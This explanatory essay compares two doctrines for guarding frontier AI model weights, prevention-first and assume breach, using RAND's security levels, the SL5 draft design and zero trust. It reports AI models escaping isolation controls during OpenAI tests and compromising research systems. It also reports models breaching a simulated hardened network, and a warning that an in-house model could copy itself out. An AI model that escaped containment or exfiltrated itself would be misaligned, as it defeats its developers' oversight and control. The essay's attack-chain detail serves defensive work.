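# Assume breach or prevent first: how frontier AI developers should defend model weights

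## How model weights are stolen and what the two doctrines recommend

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns from enormous quantities of text and other data during training, and they encode what the model can do. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, usually keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model's answers. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, so those weights don't need protection from theft. For other companies, theft is a serious worry because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer.

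Specialists disagree about what developers should prioritise when guarding model weights. Advocates of prevention-first think effort should go first into stopping attackers from gaining access to the weights. Under the other doctrine, assume breach, developers should design their defences as if an attacker were already inside.

The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It attributes the appeal of theft largely to cost. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. By the estimate RAND used, generating text with a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run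 the model. The thief also needs chips and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so the developer's service keeps running. The developer cannot delete the copy from someone else's disk. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

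In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI systems, ranked the loss of expensive intellectual property below two other harms. The first is that a thief can remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the second is that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. A state that lags in AI would get a rival's model without having to train it, and perhaps some of the methods behind it. A criminal group would get a capable assistant with no company monitoring its queries, or a model it could sell.

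### The five stages of a theft

Security professionals describe an attack as a chain of steps, called the "cyber kill chain". For weight theft, the chain has five stages: entry, movement through the network, access to the weights, transfer out, and use by the thief.

Entry means getting a foothold, such as a working login or a program running on one employee's laptop. RAND catalogued 38 attack vectors in nine categories, and many of them are ways in. Attackers exploit software that the owner has not updated, or flaws that only they know about ("zero-days"). They trick employees out of passwords, tamper with a supplier's product, or bribe someone. A USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device costs $180. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came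 out. The controls at this stage are prompt updates, hardware login keys, checks on suppliers and staff, and locked doors.

The first device an attacker reaches will seldom hold the weights, so the attacker must move through the network to reach them. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA) in *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021), intruders usually map the network, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine. Segmentation, which divides a network into zones with a checkpoint between them, slows this down, as does giving each account only the permissions its owner needs. Monitoring can detect the unusual logins that this movement tends to produce. Some defenders also plant a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when somebody opens it, though RAND notes that many experts think honeypots are ineffective.

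At the third stage, the attacker reaches a place where they can read the weights. Encrypting the stored file offers limited protection because the weights must be decrypted to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to address this by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a sealed region of the processor that runs only approved code. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use on AI chips. Organisational controls include keeping few copies, making staff work through software that never exposes the raw weights, and reducing the number of people with access. RAND's benchmark for its third security level allows 20 people to make copies of the weights and 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network.

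Transfer out, or exfiltration, is the moving of data out of an organisation's systems without permission. Weights are bulkier than most secrets, and frontier weights run to terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques behind a model, which sit in code, documents and researchers' heads and can leak in a brief conversation. An unrestricted link of ten gigabits per second can still carry a terabyte in about thirteen minutes. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, makes the transfer take longer. Alerts on unusual outbound traffic and searches for storage devices at the door also help defend against exfiltration.

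In the last stage, the thief runs the weights on other hardware. The developer's technical controls no longer reach the copy, and any further response depends largely on outsiders such as governments. RAND called planning for this stage important but left it out of scope.

Real thefts can skip stages. A disgruntled researcher, for example, starts at the third. An armed group can carry off the servers without a network connection, and an attacker can query the public service millions of times and train an imitation on the answers without entering the building or the network. RAND counted all of these as ways to steal a model, which is one reason it warned that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for a gap in another.

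### Sorting the controls by function

Security controls can be sorted by what the defender is trying to achieve, as well as by the stage of the attack. The usual scheme for this is the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which divides security work into six functions (NIST, 2024).

| Function | Meaning | Example for weights | Stages where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
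| Govern | Setting strategy, roles and oversight | Giving the security team a veto over product decisions | All |
| Identify | Knowing one's assets, suppliers and risks | Finding every copy of the weights | Before entry |
| Protect | Safeguards that make incidents less likely or less harmful | Login keys, segmentation, egress limits | Entry to transfer |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | Alerts on unusual outbound traffic | Entry to transfer |
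| Respond | Acting on an incident once it is known | Cutting off a compromised account | From discovery onwards |
| Recover | Restoring what the incident damaged | Rebuilding compromised servers | After containment |

The framework gives neither doctrine much help. NIST advises organisations to address the functions concurrently and adds that their order implies nothing about importance.

The functions also only partly match the two doctrines: "protect" is not limited to prevention-first, and assume breach involves more than "detect, respond and recover". For example, RAND classes an egress limit under "protect", but the limit takes effect only once someone is in a position to send the weights out, so it also fits assume breach. The same applies to segmentation. Deciding which doctrine a control belongs to therefore requires knowing the stage at which it acts as well as its function.

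"Recover" fits weights badly. NIST uses it to mean restoring assets and operations, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has them. It has lost exclusive possession, which no backup can restore. Recovery planning for weights therefore has to cover the whole period after a successful theft, including actions outside the developer's own systems. There is little existing guidance on this. RAND labelled each group of its recommended measures with a function from the framework's previous version. It used "respond" for two groups, incident response (containing, investigating and ending a known intrusion) and honeypots, and "recover" for none. However, its benchmark for the lowest level includes a team that can contain and recover from a rudimentary breach.

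### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

The defence a developer needs depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each.

| Class | Rough resources | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
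| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
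| OC5 | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with state support | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The levels came from a scoring exercise in which experts judged how likely an operation of each class was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company with only basic protections. A score of 1 meant a chance of at most 20 percent, and a 5 meant more than 80 percent. A countermeasure generally went into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1. Bribery, for example, scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it belong at SL3. Getting an agent hired scored 1 up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so it first becomes a concern at SL4. The scores are rounded expert judgements, adjusted in discussion, and RAND did not offer the benchmarks as a formal standard.

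Each level includes everything below it. SL1 is little more than what a modern cloud provider supplies, and SL2 is good industry practice applied without gaps. At SL3 the developer restricts who and what can touch the weights. From SL4 on, hardware has to enforce the critical rules because the developer can no longer trust software to do so. SL5 adds complete network isolation for weights outside production use. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, with each layer meant to hold if all the others fail. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. It also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations it is meant to stop, while systems at the lower levels "can likely" thwart theirs.

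The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement bears on the choice between the two doctrines, because anyone who expects defenses to fail against a top-tier state has reason to plan for what happens after attackers get in.

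Even so, the scale has become the field's common vocabulary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and levels in 2026 and used them to build a parallel scale for techniques. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* uses SL5 as a design target for facilities that run trained models, and Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 in 2025.

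### The two doctrines

Prevention-first concentrates on the first three stages. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so an alarm that sounds after the transfer comes too late to save the weights, and the surest protection is to keep attackers from reaching them. In practice this means fast patching, few copies, few people with access, narrow interfaces, confidential computing and, for the most dangerous models, isolation from the internet. Supporters can accept that these barriers sometimes fail and still hold that the next engineer or the next million dollars does more good there than anywhere else. Much of RAND's benchmark takes this approach, and its central theme for SL3 is reducing the attack surface, the sum of the points at which an attacker could get in.

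Under assume breach, defenders operate on "the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment", as the NSA put it in its 2021 guidance. The NSA advises them to deny access by default, log and inspect activity, and limit what any one compromised account can reach. The architecture most closely tied to this view is zero trust, which checks the identity, device and context of each request instead of granting access because of network location. In one of the NSA's examples, an intruder has a valid password but is using an unknown device. The password is often enough on a traditional network, but a zero trust system refuses the request and records the attempt. A developer applying assume breach to weights would spend its next million dollars on detection, egress limits, rehearsed incident response and recovery planning.

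Few authors defend either view alone. The same NSA guidance says that a mature zero trust system will prevent intrusions as well as detect and contain them, and the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) says the approach "augments" perimeter security. RAND, on the other side, includes some degree of zero trust at every level from SL1 to SL4, and at SL3 tells developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities. Both camps want developers to prevent breaches and contain them, but they disagree about which work should come first. For example, they would disagree about whether a developer with ten new security engineers should first assign them to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, or to monitor and throttle data leaving the data centre.

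Whether a developer should assume breach or prevent first depends partly on three questions. The first is whether limits on outbound data work. If a cap can make stealing the weights very slow without seriously disrupting the developer's own business, an intruder inside the network is much less dangerous. The second is whether anyone would notice the intrusion in time. This requires dwell time, the time between an attacker's entry and its discovery, to be shorter than the time the attacker needs to find the weights and move them out. The third is what anyone can do after a theft. If the answer is almost nothing, money spent preparing for one is largely wasted, and the argument for prevention is stronger.

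The remaining question is whether money, staff or attention given to prevention reduces what detection and response receive. If it does, a developer has to choose between the two doctrines. But companies that invest heavily in barriers may also tend to invest in monitoring, in which case the choice is much less stark than the two labels suggest.

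## The case for putting prevention first

Most security work relies on the victim being able to repair the damage afterwards. A company that loses a password issues a new one, and a hospital that loses its servers to an attack rebuilds them from backups. Neither remedy works for copied weights, so advocates of prevention-first want developers to put effort into controls that act before the transfer.

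The expected harm from theft is the damage a stolen model could do, multiplied by the chance that an attacker reaches the weights, the chance that nobody then stops the transfer, and the share of the damage that no later response can undo. That last share is small for a stolen password, because a reset makes the password useless. It may be close to one for weights, although governments might be able to restrict what a thief does with the copy. Halving either chance halves the expected harm, but if the last share is close to one, improving the response after a theft barely reduces it.

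The irreversibility of weight theft is a reason against spending on recovery, but it does not by itself show that barriers are better than alarms. An alarm that sounds halfway through a transfer also acts before the loss is complete, as does a cap on transfer speed. Advocates of prevention need further arguments about how well each approach works to justify ranking keeping attackers out above catching them inside.

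The loss is also permanent, but a stolen model loses value as others catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the best openly published models four to six months behind the frontier, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news report. Stealing an ordinary commercial model may therefore give a thief less than a year's head start. Advocates of prevention have a different kind of model in mind. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives as its main use case a company close to automating AI research. A thief could use such a company's model to develop its successor, and a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking.

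### Why barriers should come before alarms

One argument for prevention is that it reduces the workload of the people who watch for intrusions. Suppose a team can investigate 50 alerts a day and automated attacks generate 500. The team will skip nine in ten, and the skipped alerts may include the one from a stealthy, serious attack. Closing the holes that ordinary attackers use removes most of those alerts, since nobody needs to investigate an attempt on a service that has been shut down.

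AI has strengthened this argument by making ordinary attacks easier. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in November 2026 that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities at enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's David Chismon argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defences will struggle to keep pace. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), which covers Chismon's warning, also reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real outside systems during security tests that summer. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Better basic security would have stopped at least some of these intrusions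 without anyone having to notice them.

Hardening can also make monitoring easier. On a typical company network, thousands of programs exchange data constantly, and an intruder's traffic looks much like the rest. If only a handful of approved programs can touch the weights, any other program that tries is suspicious. Thiergart argued in 2025 that every added piece of complexity opens more attack surface, so the highest security level requires developers to simplify their systems radically. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code. Removing software also reduces the work of patching, which is substantial. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month of 2026.

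The remaining argument is that some preventive measures have long lead times. A developer can write an incident response plan or tune its alerts far faster than it can put up a shielded building. Security features in chips take longer still. Chipmakers must include them before "tapeout", when a finished design goes to the factory, so a developer has to request them while the chip is still being designed. Nevo, the first author of RAND's report on securing weights, thinks the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. Nevo says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

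This is a good reason to start on buildings and chips now, but a weaker reason to give prevention most of the budget, because a developer could place its orders with chipmakers this year and still spend most of this year's security budget on detection.

### The SL5 Task Force's design

The most detailed plan for preventing breaches by the strongest attackers is version 0.1 of a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 to bring frontier developers to RAND's highest security level. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from those developers.

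The draft plans for RAND's top class of attacker, OC5, which has 1,000 people, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. These attackers know techniques years ahead of the public state of the art and can use access that a state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues expect them to hack, bribe or plant insiders, tamper with supplies, enter buildings and read the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. The draft's goals are to protect research secrets as well as weights, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

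The outermost layer is an air gap. The developer trains and runs its most sensitive models on a separate network, the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network, so an attacker who takes over an employee's ordinary laptop has no path from it to the weights. The network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, but data travelling between them must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that if one has a flaw, the other still protects the data. Every terminal and server on the network must be in a "Red Zone", a room built to rules adapted from those US intelligence agencies use for their most secret material. A Red Zone has unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against stray radio signals, and no windows except where safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors and may not bring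 in wireless devices.

The Weight Enclaves are smaller isolated networks inside this one. They contain the few systems that need direct access to the weights to train the model, run it, fine-tune it or study its internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single facility and cannot connect directly to an enclave elsewhere. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and anything above that limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

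The enclaves also run only programs that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, a policy known as allow-by-exception. Most computers run any program unless something blocks it. Researchers may not write and run code interactively in the enclaves. They have more freedom in the wider SL5 Network, where AI models can write and run research experiments without full human review, provided that the experiments stay in confined machines with few privileges.

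The next layer is the AI chip, or accelerator. In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor called the host controls the accelerator, so whoever takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to block this access. It would receive encrypted data, decrypt it only internally, and encrypt the results before the host could access them. It would also encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, reject unsigned code, and detect physical tampering, perhaps erasing its secrets in response.

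No commercial chip yet does all this. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depend on a protected region of the host processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. Current products also lack a defence against "composition" attacks, in which an intruder combines operations that are each permitted but together leak data. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible fixes. Firmware on the chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, or the developer could allow only bundles of operations that it has verified in advance.

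The last layer is people, and the draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for those entrusted with the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and candidates for the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their referees. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at SenL-3 and above report foreign contacts, and SenL-5 holders accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

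The design partly assumes breach. It treats the accelerator's own host as untrusted, in case an intruder is already in the server, and limits outgoing data in case everything else fails. The emphasis on barriers is also partly due to the draft's scope, since this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves many others to existing standards.

The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft also cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its successor autonomously. If the essay's estimate is right, the models that most need SL5 could exist before developers have that option.

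### What good practice can and cannot stop

The best recent evidence for prevention concerns common attackers. In a blog post on 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, and added that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. Martin (2026) quoted the statement at length in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using software originally built for authorised security testing, which lets AI agents search for weaknesses continuously and cheaply. None of the weaknesses was new. Attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but they could not find one that the company had already removed.

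This should not be extended to the attackers in the SL5 threat model. The NCSC judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. A top-tier state operation has far more resources, including unknown software flaws and people it can place inside the company. According to the FBI, state-sponsored groups use at least one of these tools, but nothing suggests that they reserve their best methods for it. The NCSC can also count only the attacks that somebody noticed. It described today's tools as noisy and warned that future ones might be built for stealth.

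Stopping nearly all attacks is less reassuring when a single success is permanent. A developer that faces 1,000 serious attempts a year and stops 99.9 percent of them should still expect to lose its weights about once a year. Most companies could tolerate that rate of intrusion if they could clean up afterwards, but a developer can't undo the theft of its weights, even if good practice stops every other attack.

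A week after the NCSC's statement, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a test of how well good security practice holds up against the newest models. The test used a simulated company network that followed many recommended practices, had stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations, and contained no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. KBY Technologies reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168 and that its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

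The test has large gaps as evidence of what would happen at a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration mistake gave them more internal access at the start than the testers intended. Nobody was defending the network, so the test did not show whether a security team would have caught the models. The NCSC thought such attacks would probably be detectable, and warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Even so, the result is some evidence that following standard advice is not enough to keep attackers out.

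The NCSC responded by asking for more prevention. Its first priority for technical teams was to take systems off the internet wherever possible, and it wanted the rest patched within hours instead of days. A supporter of assume breach can reply that the same passage asked whether teams could detect suspicious activity and isolate a compromised system. The advice still puts reducing exposure first, but the NCSC wrote it for organisations in general, most of which have nothing as irreplaceable as frontier weights.

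### The lack of a working example

Critics of prevention-first can fairly object that no one has shown state-proof security at a working AI company. The SL5 draft is a plan, and it acknowledges that it is unclear whether private background checks can be good enough without government help, whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a top-tier state, and whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. The air-gapped network also needs training data from outside, which an attacker may have poisoned, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated opponents.

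Isolation has also failed in practice at OpenAI. The company acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test them fully, and the controls were presumably much weaker than a complete air gap. The episode can support both the prevention advocates' case for stronger isolation and the assume-breach advocates' case for planning around its failure, but it does show that a developer's confidence in its barriers can be misplaced.

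Nevo proposes building the missing example in stages. The US government would first fund small pilot facilities that run trained models but do not train new ones. Engineers could test each component there before anyone committed to full-scale construction. In an emergency, a pilot could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need the highest protection. Some groundwork has begun. The short brief *Securing AI from exfiltration* mentions prototyping by the SL5 Task Force and separate work on highly secure computing clusters by a group called Intelligence Security Lab.

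Another answer is that barriers can be worth having even if they don't stop everyone. Thiergart admits that the effort is probably about three years late, but still expects developers to be able to make attacks much more expensive. A developer that shuts out criminal groups and most states reduces the number of parties who might hold its model, even if two or three intelligence agencies can still get in. Those agencies have their own reasons to keep the model away from terrorists. This answer seems the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on SL5 ever working. But it concedes that the most capable states may still get in, so the developer needs some plan for when they do.

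### The cost of isolation to research

Developers might refuse to use even a design that worked. Researchers make progress by trying things quickly, and in a Weight Enclave they would have to get each piece of code tested and signed before running it. Those who study a model's internal workings would be most affected, because their experiments need the weights themselves and can produce large amounts of data that would not be allowed to leave the enclave. Safety research would also suffer, because much of it consists of testing how the newest model behaves, which requires many people to have access to the system the enclave is meant to seal off.

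The restrictions on people could be as burdensome as those on code. If every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, and only SenL-5 holders may enter one unescorted, a researcher at any lower level needs an escort to use a terminal. A developer would have to clear a large part of its research staff to the top level or accept long queues for escorts. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the compartmentalisation usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government clearances take too long for the industry, many of its engineers are not US citizens, and few want to move to a data centre in the desert.

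Training across several sites may become impossible, because large training runs exchange huge volumes of data between chips and the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. One idea, labelled speculative in the draft, is to let each site train separately and carry the accumulated updates between sites once a day on physical media. An air-gapped model also cannot answer customers over the internet, so the developer would lose that income. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less once a model earns more by doing research inside the company than by serving the public, but developers may disagree.

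Competition makes all of these burdens harder to accept. Nevo points out that a company that invests heavily in security alone falls behind rivals that don't, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI companies are pursuing stronger protection while trying not to slow development.

Advocates reply that developers can prepare now and accept the slowdown later. Nevo proposes building the tools for SL5 without requiring anyone to deploy them immediately, so building them would not in itself slow AI progress. The two-part layout of the SL5 draft serves a similar purpose by applying the strictest rules only to systems that touch the weights, which leaves room for fast experiments elsewhere. Others regard some loss of speed as normal. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman,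 a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that controls on AI agents inevitably involve trade-offs in capability and speed, and calls this a familiar challenge in cybersecurity.

None of them estimates the size of the slowdown, so the trade-off is hard to judge. Postponing SL5 also has a drawback, because a developer would need to begin the switch just as its models started to speed up its research, when each week of delay would do the most harm and rivals might be close behind. The transition could then take up to six months, during which the model it most wants to protect would still be on the older, weaker systems.

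## The case for assuming the attacker is already inside

Until a developer has defences like the SL5 design, it has to run its models on networks that a capable state can probably enter. US security officials already saw their own networks this way in 2010. That December, Debora Plunkett, who headed the NSA directorate that protects national security information, told a security forum that "there's no such thing as 'secure' any more", as Fox News reported. Plunkett said the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed, so the NSA had to assume they would get in and build its systems accordingly. Mike McConnell, a former head of the agency, told the same forum that an outside inspection of major computer systems had found intruders in every system of consequence it examined.

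Defenses at a network's edge give little protection against someone who already works inside it. When WikiLeaks began publishing 250,000 US diplomatic cables, officials suspected an army private of leaking them.

### From firewalls to zero trust

The idea was older than Plunkett's speech. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of security specialists, was already publicising the limits of trusting devices because of their place on a network. John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the name "zero trust", as Rose, Borchert and colleagues recount in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), NIST's guide to the subject.

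Google put the idea into practice after Operation Aurora, a 2009 intrusion in which attackers stole some of its intellectual property. Google traced the intrusion to China. The web page *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* dates the start of BeyondCorp, Google's redesign of how employees reach internal applications, to that attack. Ward (2014) explained in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who gets past a company's firewall can fairly easily reach everything on the internal network, and that mobile devices and cloud services make the firewall harder to maintain. Google therefore stopped giving its internal network special privileges and moved its corporate applications onto the internet. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues describe the design in *BeyondCorp*. It treats the office network as untrusted, like any other network, and grants access based on the user, the device and the device's condition.

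Google says most of its employees use BeyondCorp every day, which shows that a very large technology company can work this way. But Google built it for office applications, and the SL5 draft does the opposite by taking the most sensitive systems off the internet.

To explain zero trust, Rose and colleagues compare a traditional network to an airport, where passengers who have gone through security once are trusted equally and can walk to any gate. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, so that passing one check gives access to very little.

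The NSA's guidance followed in February 2021, shortly after investigators uncovered the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The NSA described how zero trust would limit such a compromised product. The product could still download the malicious update, but the network would probably stop it from contacting the attacker by blocking any connection that nobody had approved. The NSA also advised organisations to design "from the inside out", by first protecting their most critical data, which for an AI developer would be the model weights, and then securing every path to it.

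That same month NIST published Special Publication 800-172, a set of extra security requirements for organisations, mainly government contractors, that hold sensitive but unclassified information and expect advanced attackers. It combines three strategies. A penetration-resistant architecture makes it hard to get in, damage-limiting operations help defenders find intruders and restrict what they can do, and resilient design keeps essential functions running during an attack. The requirements include approval by two people for critical operations, active searches for intruders that alarms have missed, and periodic rebuilding of systems from a trusted copy.

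Rebuilding is the purest example of assuming breach, because it can remove an intruder nobody has found. But it cannot retrieve weights the intruder has already taken, so the first two strategies matter more than rebuilding for an AI developer.

### How zero trust handles a request to load weights

NIST and the NSA wrote their guidance for ordinary organisations, but the design also applies to AI developers. Suppose a researcher wants to load a new model's weights onto a group of servers for an experiment.

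The request first reaches a gateway, which NIST calls a policy enforcement point, in front of the weight store. The gateway treats the request the same way whether it comes from the office or a hotel. The researcher proves who they are with a password and a hardware login key. The laptop also has to prove its identity, for example with a certificate the company installed. A monitoring system reports whether the laptop is missing security updates or running unapproved software.

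A program called the policy engine then decides whether to grant access. It checks the researcher's identity, the device's identity and context such as the time, the location and the researcher's past behaviour against the rule for these particular weights. The rule might allow members of one team to load this model onto one approved set of servers, but not to download the file.

If the engine approves, a companion program called the policy administrator issues a credential for this session and instructs the gateway to open the connection. The credential works only for this model, and the developer might set it to expire after an hour. The engine can revoke it earlier if the laptop shows signs of infection or the researcher behaves unusually. The engine also logs every decision, including refusals, so the security team can investigate failed attempts.

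A thief who has the researcher's password can't use it from an unknown device, as in the NSA's example, and also lacks the login key. But the password may still open an older system that requires only a password, such as a forgotten internal wiki, where the thief might learn who is allowed to handle the weights. Such gaps are likely, since Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run zero trust alongside older perimeter defences.

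A better-equipped thief gets further.

| What the thief controls | What the thief can do | What still blocks the thief |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's password | Open old systems that need only a password | The login key and device checks |
| The researcher's laptop during a session | Load the model onto the approved servers and use it | The rules against downloading the file or opening other models |
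| The laptop and account of someone who may copy weights | Copy the file | A second person's approval or an egress limit, if the developer has them |
| The policy administrator | Open any connection the gateway controls | Only controls that work independently of the gateway |

A thief with the researcher's laptop can do whatever the researcher can. Zero trust limits the thief to the researcher's permissions and makes odd behaviour easier to spot, but it cannot distinguish a careful thief from the real researcher. Rose and colleagues therefore conclude that attackers will concentrate on the accounts with access to what they want. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, the 20 people who may copy the weights become the obvious targets.

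### Why AI developers have so many ways in

Zero trust matters most to an organisation that cannot keep every account safe. Suppose a developer's staff, contractors and suppliers hold 2,000 accounts between them, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that an attacker compromises at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. Halving the risk for every account only reduces this to about 63 percent. But if only 50 of the accounts can reach the weights, the chance that at least one of those 50 is compromised is about 5 percent.

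Real attackers target the 50 privileged accounts rather than picking at random, and they try to reach them from ordinary accounts. The 5 percent figure is therefore too optimistic, but the comparison shows why supporters of assume breach would rather build barriers around the weights than around the whole company.

Outsiders have reportedly gained access to AI developers' systems already. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor, on the day it launched a restricted release. Reaching a model is different from copying its weights. The essay also describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology.

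The danger from suppliers is clearest in an attack on the backup company ConnectWise, which Todd describes in *FBI ARTEX Alert*. In October 2026 a Chinese state-aligned group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes. The group then used stolen credentials for ConnectWise applications that customers had already approved, and gained access to the Microsoft 365 environments of more than 2,250 customers. The customers' own passwords made no difference because the applications logged in without a user.

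Cloud providers add another group of outsiders, since their staff and software run the machines where many developers keep their models. The developer's own AI models may also become insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model running inside the company could try to copy itself out. Background checks and entry controls can't keep out a model that the company built itself, but permissions and monitoring can limit what it does.

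Current defences also fall well short of what is needed to stop the most capable attackers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that the leading AI companies were at or just below RAND's SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. SL3 is not meant to stop states. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to Anthropic's systems, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Anthropic also limits what it publishes about its security, so outsiders may not know about some of its defences.

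### The December 2026 reports of intrusions into US agencies

If governments with decades of experience and large security budgets can't keep intruders out, a young AI company probably can't either. Supporters of assume breach have often made this argument, and events in late 2026 gave them a new example.

On 4 December the New York Times reported that US officials believed hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) lists the likely targets as the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the Agriculture Department and a system used by the CIA. The hackers used Artex, a tool that directs a team of AI agents through the steps of an attack. A Chinese engineer had released it that summer for defensive testing. Officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry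 out several intrusions in quick succession. China generally denies such accusations, and Reuters could not verify the report.

The NSA, which had advised others to assume breach for more than a decade, also suffered an intrusion in 2026. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) mentions it and two incidents at the FBI as part of the same run of incidents at US security agencies.

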